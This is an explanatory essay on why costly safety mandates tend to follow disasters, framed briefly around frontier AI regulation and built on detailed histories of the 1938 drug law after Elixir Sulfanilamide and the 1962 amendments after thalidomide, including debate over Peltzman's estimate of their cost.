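# Catastrophes as the trigger for costly safety mandates

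## Why safety rules so often follow disasters

A safety mandate is a legal requirement that makes firms give up money, time or capability to prevent harm. Many of the most expensive ones in the United States followed a disaster. In 1937 a medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to give the government evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Congress tightened drug testing again in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, most of them abroad. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to costly changes in American reactors. New chemical plant rules followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, and new drilling rules followed the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

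*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, calls the pattern of safety rules following disasters a "commonplace" among scholars of regulation. Lawrence Rothenberg, whom the study quotes, treats this "tragedy narrative" as an alternative to capture theory, the view that regulated industries get the rules they want. In the narrative, a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials respond. Even a book can be the trigger, as when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* eased the way for the federal food and drug law of 1906.

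There are plenty of exceptions. Jonathan Wiener pointed out in *Recalibrating Risk* (2014) that some crises bring little or only cosmetic change, and that some rules arrive without a crisis. He and his colleagues later compared oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the book *Policy Shock*, and the economist Matthew Kahn has studied whether disasters influence congressional votes.

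Governments must now decide whether to impose large safety costs on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, before AI has caused a disaster comparable to these. Part of the debate is whether legislators will act without a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming AI event short of irreversible catastrophe.

### Why prevention is hard to pass in quiet times

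Suppose a rule would make 20 chemical companies spend $25 million each on stronger storage tanks, which would cut the yearly chance of a major accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The accident would do $10 billion of damage. Over ten years the rule would cost $500 million and save about $1 billion on average, so it is worth having. But spread over 100 million people, the saving comes to $10 each. Hardly any citizen will read a bill to save $10, while each company has $25 million at stake and good reason to hire lobbyists.

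The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified regulatory politics by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. A subsidy that benefits one industry at everyone's expense produces what he called client politics. A safety mandate usually does the reverse, imposing costs on an industry to protect a scattered public. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because someone has to rouse that public against an organized opponent. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, repeats another reviewer's good objection that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is usually the case with rare accidents, because the companies can calculate exactly what the tanks will cost, but the people the tanks would save don't know who they are.

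In a discussion of the economic theory of regulation, Cary Coglianese adds that voters who do not follow policy cannot punish politicians who act against their interests, while firms with a lot at stake can help fund campaigns.

It is also hard to tell whether a safety rule has worked. In the example, the chance of ten years without an accident is about 82 percent without the rule and about 90 percent with it. A quiet decade is therefore almost no evidence that the tanks worked, and a company that wants its money back can use it to argue that they were unnecessary. Quiet years can also lead managers inside a firm to accept a known fault because it has not yet caused an accident, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

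Many political scientists partly blame voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage, so politicians have far too little incentive to prepare.

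Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think the public cares more about prevention than election returns suggest. Voters may not reward spending they want if they never hear about it, and prevention, unlike relief, gets little news coverage. In the paper's national surveys, a large majority backed more money for prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would favor candidates who provided it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also pass about as often as other measures. The paper cites evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

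Their respondents were not a random sample of Americans, and both studies deal with storms, floods or epidemics, where taxpayers pay and no industry fights the measure. But if Gilens and colleagues are right, public short-sightedness is a smaller obstacle to safety mandates than low publicity and organized opposition, both of which a disaster can change quickly.

### From the event to the law

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a known problem up the political agenda. The term is most closely associated with Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters affect policy. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can reveal present and future harms, mobilize groups around the failures behind them, and lead to intensive debate, though how they work varies over time and across fields. When one of the tanks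 bursts, the scattered beneficiaries of the tank rule become identifiable, and some of them form an organization. Wiener lists features that affect the response, including an identifiable victim or villain, surprise, and closeness to home. He also suggests that a safer society may find the same event more scandalous.

Alarm then spreads from person to person. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. After the explosion, everyone has an example. In an informational cascade, people who know little about storage tanks take their neighbors' worry as evidence, and their own worry becomes evidence for the next person. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval. The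 two cascades reinforce each other, and each round of talk makes the accident easier to recall, which raises the risk people perceive. Kuran and Sunstein call the whole process an availability cascade.

Some people stir up public alarm on purpose. Environmental groups cite Three Mile Island to argue for tighter rules, and corporations publicize enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein grant that such campaigns can overcome "public torpor" about a neglected problem, but they worry more about expensive laws against minor risks. They cite the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, as an example, though many environmentalists would dispute that judgment. To guard against such errors, they propose peer review, cost-benefit analysis, and better insulating civil servants from public pressure. Alarm can spread in the same way whether or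 not the danger is real, so a loud outcry is poor evidence that a risk is large.

Nor does an outcry write a statute. John Kingdon's 1984 account of policymaking in Washington, which Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain in detail, has three "streams" that run mostly independently:

1. Problems compete for attention, and a sudden event can push one of them forward. In a crowded agenda even a major event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry that people already had.
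2. Proposals develop slowly among specialists, officials and interest groups, who revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. This can take years.
3. Politicians need a motive and an opportunity to act, which may come from a change in the national mood or from an election.

A policy window is the short period in which all three line up and a law that opponents could previously block can pass. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Because attention shifts faster than people can draft a law, a proposal has a much better chance if it already exists when the disaster happens. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A law passed after a disaster may therefore have been drafted long before it, possibly to address a different problem.

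Kingdon's scheme is very popular but rather loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report the complaint that researchers who apply it use the same terms but define them differently. It is also easy to conclude that a window must have been open simply because a law passed. The scheme is safer as a guide to what to look for in the record (an earlier draft, the people who pushed it, a shift in political conditions) than as a way to predict which disasters will produce laws.

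### Why attention falls again

The opportunity to act after a disaster passes partly because people learn what a solution would require. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and a few interest groups are worried, although conditions are usually worse then than when the public later notices. In the second stage, often after a dramatic event, the public becomes alarmed but is confident that the country can fix the problem soon. In the third, people learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups, because the arrangements that cause the harm also benefit someone, often millions of people. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored. In the final stage, the problem receives less attention for a long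 period, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. They typically hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting once the dramatic pictures stop. Industrial safety fits this description quite well.

Congress tends to vote on a safety mandate during the enthusiasm stage, while firms and their customers bear the compliance cost later, when fewer people are watching. We would therefore expect pressure for rollback, meaning the later repeal, weakening, delay or under-enforcement of the mandate.

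Downs thought that institutions and programs created at the peak of public concern "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered. A later test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that government organizational activity peaks when public concern is greatest or just after. The institutions are less certain to last. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind the War on Poverty, but Congress replaced it within three years of his article and abolished its successor in 1981.

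Officials may keep a disaster in mind long after voters have moved on. Wilson thought that federal agencies fear catastrophe and ridicule above all, and that each agency defines catastrophe differently. For a Food and Drug Administration official, DeLong explains, it means thalidomide babies, or an approved drug that turns out to cause cancer, however slightly. Patients who died waiting for the agency to approve a drug do not count in the same way. An agency with such fears can keep adding precautions to a mandate even after the public has lost interest in it.

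### Risks with no precedent

Everything so far assumes that the disaster happens and that enough of society survives to pass a law. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) examines rare catastrophic risks, where that assumption may fail. In the familiar tragedy of the commons, many people each have a reason to deplete a shared resource, such as a fishery, and societies can learn from experience to manage such problems together. Wiener argues that people misperceive and mismanage extreme risks that nobody has lived through, because they have no experience to learn from. The availability heuristic, which helps safety campaigners after an accident, works against them here because no example comes to mind.

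Wiener argues that the best reason for precaution before any disaster is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty as such. Even when risks are uncertain, a society can correct its rules as it goes if the accidents are small and frequent. It cannot do that if the first accident is unbearable. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar, vivid dangers. His argument does not justify every proposed precaution. A measure against one extreme risk can create another, and Wiener wants careful analysis of that trade-off.

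Inexperience may explain less than this suggests, at least for ordinary disasters. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino studied how exposure to natural disasters and knowledge of policy affect support for preparation. *Preparation versus relief* (2021), WashU's summary of their findings, attributes opposition to missing or mistaken information about the advantages of preparing, rather than to a lack of personal experience. Floods and storms have long records that anyone can consult, so the result may not apply to an unprecedented catastrophe. Still, good information may be able to build some of the support for preparation that people expect a disaster to create.

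### What a disaster changes

"The disaster caused the law" can mean at least four things, and they have different implications for acting earlier.

A disaster may reveal new facts, such as a kind of failure that engineers had ruled out or a poison that nobody had tested for. In that case regulators could have written the right rule beforehand only by luck, so they had at least one good reason for the delay.

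Often, though, the facts were already on file, in inspection reports or in records of near misses (events that could have caused great harm but caused little or none), and the disaster made them vivid. A legislator who changes her vote after such an event may be responding only to facts she could have read a year earlier. But making known facts vivid is hard to separate from providing new information, because an accident is also evidence about probability. If a company estimates one accident in 10,000 years and its critics estimate one in 100, an accident within the first ten years is nearly a hundred times likelier on the critics' figure. The accident therefore gives everyone a reason to prefer the critics' figure, even though both figures were already public.

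A disaster can also weaken an industry's opposition to a rule without changing anyone's view of the hazard. Companies that fought the rule may lose credibility or their allies in Congress. Some may decide they want a federal rule, to reassure customers or to make careless competitors bear the same costs.

Finally, a disaster may change what a bill contains. A weak bill that was already likely to pass may become stricter, or gain provisions that address little beyond the latest accident. The response can also be weak, since many of the options cost firms very little. Wiener lists responses ranging from replacing personnel and reorganizing agencies to disclosure rules, research funding, heavier penalties and stricter standards. The fact that a law followed a disaster therefore does not show that it imposed large safety costs.

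These effects usually arrive together. Separating them in a particular case takes evidence from before and after the event, and five questions bring out most of it:

1. What had someone already proposed? A finished bill that was stuck in committee suggests that the missing ingredient was political. If there was no proposal at all, the disaster may have revealed something new, or nobody may have been looking.
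2. What did the disaster change: the facts, the attention they received, the opposition, or the text of the law?
3. What did the rule cost? The answer should include delay and products that firms never made, which are much harder to count than equipment. A response is an overreaction if its expected costs exceeded its expected benefits on what officials knew when they chose it.
4. Did the rule fit the cause? A mandate can be strict, expensive and popular and still leave alone the fault that produced the accident.
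5. Did it last? Repeal is easy to spot. Missed deadlines, exemptions and a shortage of inspectors can empty a rule while its text stays on the books.

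## Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

Sulfanilamide was one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infections, and by 1937 American doctors had been prescribing it for some time as a tablet or powder. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article for the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. In early September Massengill began sending 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

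Diethylene glycol, the solvent in the elixir, destroys the kidneys. The victims were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks before they died. *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that the solvent made up about 72 percent of the product and that tests on rats, rabbits and dogs had largely cleared sulfanilamide itself. Medical journals had already published evidence that the solvent was toxic, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it.

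People died in 15 states, but sources disagree on the number of deaths. The Canadian editorial reported 71 by November 6. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives 105, while *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) and *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) give 107. Gaw also writes that most of the dead were children, but *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, lists 71 adults and 34 children among 105 deaths.

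The American Medical Association heard of the first deaths, in Tulsa, Oklahoma, on October 11. Massengill first sent telegrams asking druggists and doctors to return the product, but did not tell them that it could kill. The company sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. The agency assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. In South Carolina, one of them found a bottle on a fresh grave, where the dead man's family had followed custom and left his medicines. The FDA recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. A little under six gallons had therefore killed more than a hundred people, and at that rate the whole batch would have killed over 4,000.

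The FDA had very little legal basis for this search. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a lethal medicine as long as the label was truthful and the drug met its own stated strength. Massengill did not have to name the solvent. The FDA could seize the product as misbranded because "elixir" properly meant a solution containing alcohol, and the product contained none. Ballentine points out that the government could not have brought any charge if the company had called it a "solution". Gaw puts Massengill's fine at $26,100, but Appalachian History's *A Deadly Mistake That Led to Safer Medicine* (2019) puts it at $16,800.

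### A bill in its fifth year

Reform of the 1906 act had been before Congress since June 1933. Rexford Tugwell, assistant secretary of agriculture in the new Roosevelt administration, had brought together FDA officials and outside lawyers to write a replacement. One of the lawyers, David Cavers, wrote the most useful account of the struggle from the time. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill. To show why it was needed, the FDA assembled an exhibit of products it had little or no power to act against. A columnist named the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors".

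Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the bill had opponents in every congressional district. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to have the power to overrule the government's residue limits. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and in June 1936 the House defeated the bill over that issue by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House had still not acted on it when the first patients died from the elixir.

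Cavers thought the bill was still alive before the Elixir disaster. He wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, because manufacturers wanted a weak law rather than none. They feared that defeating the bill outright would make consumers suspicious of their products. FDA's *Part II*, the agency's own history, by contrast credits public outcry over the disaster with both reshaping the drug provisions and driving the bill through Congress. The disaster's effect on the law's content is much clearer than its effect on the timing, since nobody can know what the House would have done in 1938 without the deaths.

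### The section that the deaths added

None of the main bills before the autumn of 1937 required a company to show the government evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. Copeland's original bill would have let the FDA seize a drug that was dangerous when taken as directed, but only after it had gone on sale. Cavers conceded that the poisoning could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of these bills. He believed a licensing system would protect consumers much better, if it could be made to work. But the drafters had been told to keep the existing framework, in which the FDA policed drugs after they went on sale, and he thought anything more ambitious would have been politically impossible.

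After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short separate bill. It barred any drug that experts did not generally recognize as safe unless the secretary of agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate on May 5, 1938. A fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on June 25. The main bill was ready when the deaths opened a policy window, but its sponsors had to write its most important section afterward.

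The deaths had much less effect on the rest of the fight over the law. In March 1938, five months after the poisoning, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. The apple growers then persuaded a House committee to add a provision for court review so broad that the secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 act. The House passed it despite protests from consumer groups, but negotiators from the two chambers later cut it back. The disaster led to agreement on testing new drugs, which hardly any company wanted to oppose in public, but the industry's resistance continued as before in the older disputes.

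### How officials and women's groups used the event

New drugs had killed people before the Elixir. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded the public that dinitrophenol, which had gone on sale some years earlier, was still causing deaths and blindness. Those injuries had not led to a testing requirement. The Elixir killed many people within weeks, and all the deaths were linked to one company's product, which probably made them harder to ignore.

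The response to the deaths also depended on how people explained them. Massengill's owner said his company had made no error in manufacture and could not have foreseen the results. Congress could have treated the case as one firm's carelessness, or banned only the solvent. Campbell argued that companies were bringing out relatively untried drugs almost daily, so poisonings would continue until Congress required all medicines to be safe when taken as directed. Both houses asked the secretary of agriculture for a report. According to Gaw, the report presented the deaths as avoidable and included a Tulsa mother's letter to Roosevelt about her six-year-old daughter, along with the girl's photograph.

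*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, examines this law using Copeland's papers and the records of Congress, the FDA and the American Medical Association. Cavers's account only loosely fits the narrative of a public aroused by tragedy. The deaths received wide publicity, as even Hoge, who represented the patent-medicine makers' trade association, acknowledged in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*. But the bill received hardly any. By Cavers's count, it made the front page of the *New York Times* once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the act, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

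Most of the steady pressure came from FDA officials, a few members of Congress and national women's organizations, which Cavers called the law's most active public supporters. Fourteen of these organizations had prepared a criticism of the weakened Senate bill in March 1937, months before anyone took the Elixir. Cavers was on their side and resented the newspapers' silence, so he may have underrated public feeling. But his evidence suggests that the disaster had its effect mainly by giving a small, organized group an example that legislators could not easily answer, and less by rousing the whole country.

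### How the 1938 procedure worked

The new section was a form of premarket approval, a rule that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it. Cavers and Hoge set out the procedure in detail:

1. A company had to decide whether its product was a "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for the uses on its label. A new solvent, combination, dose or use could turn an old drug into a new one.
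2. For a new drug, the company filed an application containing its safety tests, the ingredients, the manufacturing methods, the proposed label and any samples the government required.
3. The secretary of agriculture could refuse the application after a hearing. The permitted grounds were inadequate tests, results that failed to show safety, poor manufacturing controls, or too little information to judge.
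4. If the secretary did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect and the company could start selling. The secretary could extend this period to 180 days from the date of filing.
5. If new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe, the secretary could suspend the application. A company could challenge a refusal or suspension in court, but the judge had to accept the secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

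The automatic approval in step 4 was a real concession. Copeland's short bill had required a positive finding from the secretary, so an overworked office would have kept new drugs off the market by default. Under the enacted version, drugs that the office failed to review in time could go on sale. Congress closed this gap in 1962, when it required the FDA to approve each application. But even the 1938 version shifted the burden of proof by requiring companies to produce evidence of safety, whereas previously the government had to show that a label was false. Wax writes that the FDA began to change from a policing agency into one that oversaw the evaluation of new drugs.

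The rule was well suited to preventing another disaster like the Elixir. Sulfanilamide was already in use, but the solvent would have made the product a new drug under the rule, and an adequate animal test would have shown that it was toxic. The new-drug section took effect as soon as Roosevelt signed the act, while most of the act took effect a year later.

Reviewing a drug's formula does not protect patients from bad ingredients or careless manufacturing. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* reports that more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia died in 2022 in poisonings associated with cough syrups contaminated by diethylene glycol and a related chemical. Preventing such poisonings takes continual testing and inspection. The 1938 act authorized factory inspections and required applicants to describe their manufacturing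 controls, but someone still had to check those controls.

### What it cost and why it lasted

Hoge considered the new-drug provisions potentially the most important in the act, and he agreed that no company should sell a drug it had not tested. But he worried about how officials would use their power. A mistaken refusal could destroy a useful drug or delay it indefinitely, and a standard based on what experts generally believed might exclude the next Pasteur. The expense he could already see came from a different part of the act, which required some change to almost every drug and cosmetic label, and some manufacturers had thousands of products.

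Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate for the new-drug section at the time, but the cost of compliance to firms and their customers was probably modest. Medicines that experts already accepted as safe did not need an application. For other drugs, companies had to provide evidence of safety but did not have to prove separately that the drug worked. A 1977 article from the Cato Institute describes drug trials under the 1938 law, including those on people, as practically unsupervised. Applicants usually waited two months. Careful firms had presumably been doing some of this work already, since the American Medical Association had its own council to review drugs, which had not accepted the Elixir.

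The greater harm could have been drugs that companies never developed. Some people predicted that the act would stifle research, but the FDA historian Wallace Janssen, cited in Appalachian History, thought it had the opposite effect. An FDA historian is not a neutral judge, and so many new drugs appeared in the following decades that a small discouraging effect would be hard to detect. Judged on what officials knew in 1938, the section was clearly not an overreaction. An untested product had nearly killed thousands, and the section required only some animal tests and a short delay.

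The rule also lasted partly because it cost little. It applied mainly to products that had no customers yet, so no existing business had to close or rebuild its plant, and established companies had little reason to fight for repeal.

Companies have to bring new drugs to the FDA, whereas safety inspectors have to find dangerous factories themselves. Under automatic approval, which ended in 1962, an underfunded agency might still have let the rule weaken unnoticed. After that, a shortage of reviewers delayed companies' sales, which gave them a reason to want the agency properly staffed. In 1992 two changes reduced delays while keeping the review. Congress made drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA formalized accelerated approval, which lets some drugs for serious diseases go on sale based on earlier signs of benefit.

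The FDA also used the 1938 section to keep thalidomide off the American market, a more visible success than most safety rules have.

A rule can also last because too much depends on it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique, traces today's reliance on animal tests to the 1938 act, which it says adopted them in haste. It argues that drug development became locked into animal testing even though animals predict human reactions poorly. Animal tests would certainly have shown that diethylene glycol was poisonous, but that does not make them a good guide to every later drug.

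## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

In the late 1950s the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that seemed to have no side effects and no dangerous dose. It was soon sold in 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents of babies with severe malformations, often missing or shortened limbs. About a fifth of the mothers mentioned thalidomide. When he asked about it by name, half said they had taken it. Lenz warned the company on November 15 and told a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently noticed the same pattern. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

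Very few of the victims were American. Richardson-Merrell, which held the American license, had applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, and the application was one of the first assignments of a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey. Kelsey declared the application incomplete, which kept it from taking effect automatically under the 1938 law, and asked for more data. She still had not approved it when Lenz gave his warning, 14 months after the company applied. Richardson-Merrell then withdrew the application.

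Accounts differ on what Kelsey suspected. Glauberman (1997), in *The Real Thalidomide Baby*, reports that she worried about nerve damage and that people dispute whether she foresaw birth defects, while Tantibanchachai writes that she asked for evidence of safety in pregnancy. A less flattering story, that she had lost part of the file, rests on one later colleague's recollection. Her recorded objections were sound in any case. The file relied on anecdotes and on testimonials from doctors the company employed, and nobody had checked whether the rats in the safety tests absorbed the drug.

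The United States mostly avoided the thalidomide disaster, but Kelsey could not stop Richardson-Merrell from giving the drug away. While the application was pending, the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what it called clinical trials. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. Tantibanchachai counts 17 affected babies from these pregnancies, though another account gives 12 American victims.

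### A bill that began with prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly out of concern about drug prices. Wilkening (2019), in *The price of pills*, describes an earlier report on antibiotics that raised similar issues. By 1956 three manufacturers made 47.4 percent of all antibiotics, and marketing accounted for between a third and a half of the price. Kefauver's bill would have shortened drug patents, restrained marketing and lowered prices. It would also have made companies prove that their drugs worked, because patients were paying for some that did not.

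According to Xconomy's *The Enduring Success of a Healthcare Radical*, the Kennedy administration bypassed Kefauver's bill with one of its own. Officials, several senators and the drug industry had put the new bill together at a meeting Kefauver didn't know about. It dropped the patent terms and severely weakened the provisions on safety and effectiveness. Kefauver attacked it angrily on the Senate floor but restored only part of what he wanted.

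In July 1962 Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide. The drug's dangers were already public, since Lenz had issued his warning eight months earlier and many countries had banned it. But American readers now learned how close it had come to approval in the United States, and how many of their doctors had already given it to patients. Friends of Cancer Research's *A century of medical product regulation* describes the front-page *Washington Post* story that made Kelsey a heroine. Within weeks President Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to complaining that it was too weak. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October.

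Kefauver had started with provisions to increase price competition, but *Orphans in the Market* points out that most of them were missing from the final text. He used the policy window skillfully, but the scandal, which had made it very hard to vote against drug safety, gave nobody a new reason to vote for cheaper drugs. Greene and Podolsky, in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, observe that many of the problems behind the deleted provisions persist.

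### What the law required

The amendments kept the 1938 system of premarket approval and made it much more demanding.

| | Before 1962 | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for approval | Safety | Safety, and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug has its claimed effect |
| If the FDA does nothing | The drug goes on sale after the deadline | The drug stays off the market |
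| Trials on people | A company may supply any qualified investigator if it labels the drug as investigational | The company first submits animal results and a trial plan, then reports on progress; investigators keep records and obtain patients' consent |
| After approval | No general duty to report harm | Companies send the FDA reports of adverse reactions |

Congress also gave the FDA more control over drug manufacturing and prescription drug advertising. The new efficacy rule also applied to drugs the FDA had approved before 1962. *United States FDA drug approvals are persistent and polycyclic* (2020) reports that the FDA's review of these drugs took more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations off the market.

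Glauberman notes that ending automatic approval also gave officials a good deal of informal power. The law still set a timetable for decisions, but a company that refused a "voluntary" delay might have its application denied for lack of information, and a small firm spending half a million dollars a month cannot risk antagonizing its regulator.

### Whether it fitted the cause

In a 2024 article for the Cato Institute, Charles Hooper and David Henderson call the 1962 law a second thalidomide disaster, worse than the first. They object that its main new requirement concerned effectiveness, when thalidomide was an effective sedative that was unsafe in pregnancy. The FDA had been able to reject unsafe drugs since 1938. Glauberman, who is friendlier to the law, sees the same irony and adds that Kefauver had introduced his bill before the public knew of any danger.

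Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed even under the 1962 standard, because detecting the harm required a rodent strain that laboratories rarely used and an ordinary set of trials might include too few affected births. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* makes a similar point about rats and mice and calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic".

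That goes too far, because the rules on trials dealt directly with the way Americans had been harmed. A company had handed out tablets to 1,200 doctors with no duty to track them. Required follow-up might also have revealed the problem. By Tantibanchachai's figures, about one in twelve of the pregnant patients known to have taken the drug had an affected baby. The count of pregnant patients is a minimum, but with anything like that rate, a company that had to follow up its patients would have had a fair chance of noticing. The end of automatic approval was relevant too. Kelsey hadn't needed it, because she had found a way around the deadline, but a busier or more timid reviewer might have let the drug through.

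The efficacy rule is harder to connect with thalidomide. The FDA's history of the law gives the usual justification, that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, since a patient accepts a risk in return for some benefit. Kefauver argued that a useless drug does harm by taking the place of a useful one. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither has much to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Kefauver had written the efficacy rule for a different problem, and the thalidomide disaster got him the votes for it. The rule could still be a good one, but the case for it has to rest on what it prevented and the burdens it imposed.

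### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure this. He counted new chemical entities, which are compounds never before sold as drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) and *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas) describe his method.

Peltzman assumed that companies introduce more drugs, after a lag, when demand for medicine grows. He estimated this relationship from data for 1948 to 1962, measuring demand by things like prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then applied it to demand in later years and predicted that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments. The actual number was about 16, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. He also found that new drugs in the United States had fallen by 54 percent relative to those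 in Britain.

The rule was meant to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so Peltzman examined whether the fall in the number of new drugs reflected the loss of ineffective ones. He looked at how hospitals, state assistance programs and the American Medical Association had rated new drugs. Fewer than 10 percent counted as ineffective, both before and after 1962. He also reasoned that doctors would gradually abandon a drug that did not work. If the FDA was now screening out such drugs, sales of new drugs should have held up better than before, but they did not. He concluded that the rule had kept out good and bad drugs alike, and that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

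This calculation makes it easy to miss the benefit of removing useless products that were not new chemical entities. Most new products were new dosage forms, new brand names or combinations of existing drugs, and the roughly 1,000 products that the FDA later removed included many combinations. So Peltzman may well have been right that few new compounds were useless, while patients were still buying many useless products.

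### The trouble with the counterfactual

Peltzman's whole estimate depends on his belief that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments. In 1978, Grabowski and his coauthors objected that his equation accounted only for demand. If anything else had made new drugs harder to find or riskier to sell after 1962, he would have mistaken its effect for the law's.

Several things besides the law could explain the fall in new drugs after 1962. The 1950s had been an extraordinary decade for drug discovery, and companies may have used up the easier opportunities. Safety testing was becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and careful firms would have adopted some of the new tests anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that they would have become warier of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone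 fishing for the next couple of years". This last problem affects almost any study of a law that follows a disaster, because the disaster changes behavior at the same time as the law.

The FDA's other defense was that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this. Experts disagreed about which drugs were important, but most lists showed a decline. New drugs' share of sales also fell. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 accounted for 20 percent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 accounted for only 5.5 percent. This drop was slightly larger than the drop in the number of new drugs, which was about two-thirds.

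They used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from other causes. British companies faced the same science and the same shock, which was if anything greater in Britain because families there had been directly affected. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. If the American figure would have fallen threefold without the amendments, they account for the remaining factor of two. More careful versions of the calculation gave a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3, or more than a third of the total rise in the cost of developing a drug.

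This is much better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, but it includes only two years of British data from before the law. According to the study, Britain had also tightened its own rules somewhat, and British firms selling to Americans had to meet American standards, so the comparison probably understates the effect. We can be fairly confident that the amendments made new drugs substantially more expensive to develop, but much less certain that they caused the whole decline. If they caused only part of it, and we give them some credit for removing useless products, Peltzman's net loss could shrink a great deal.

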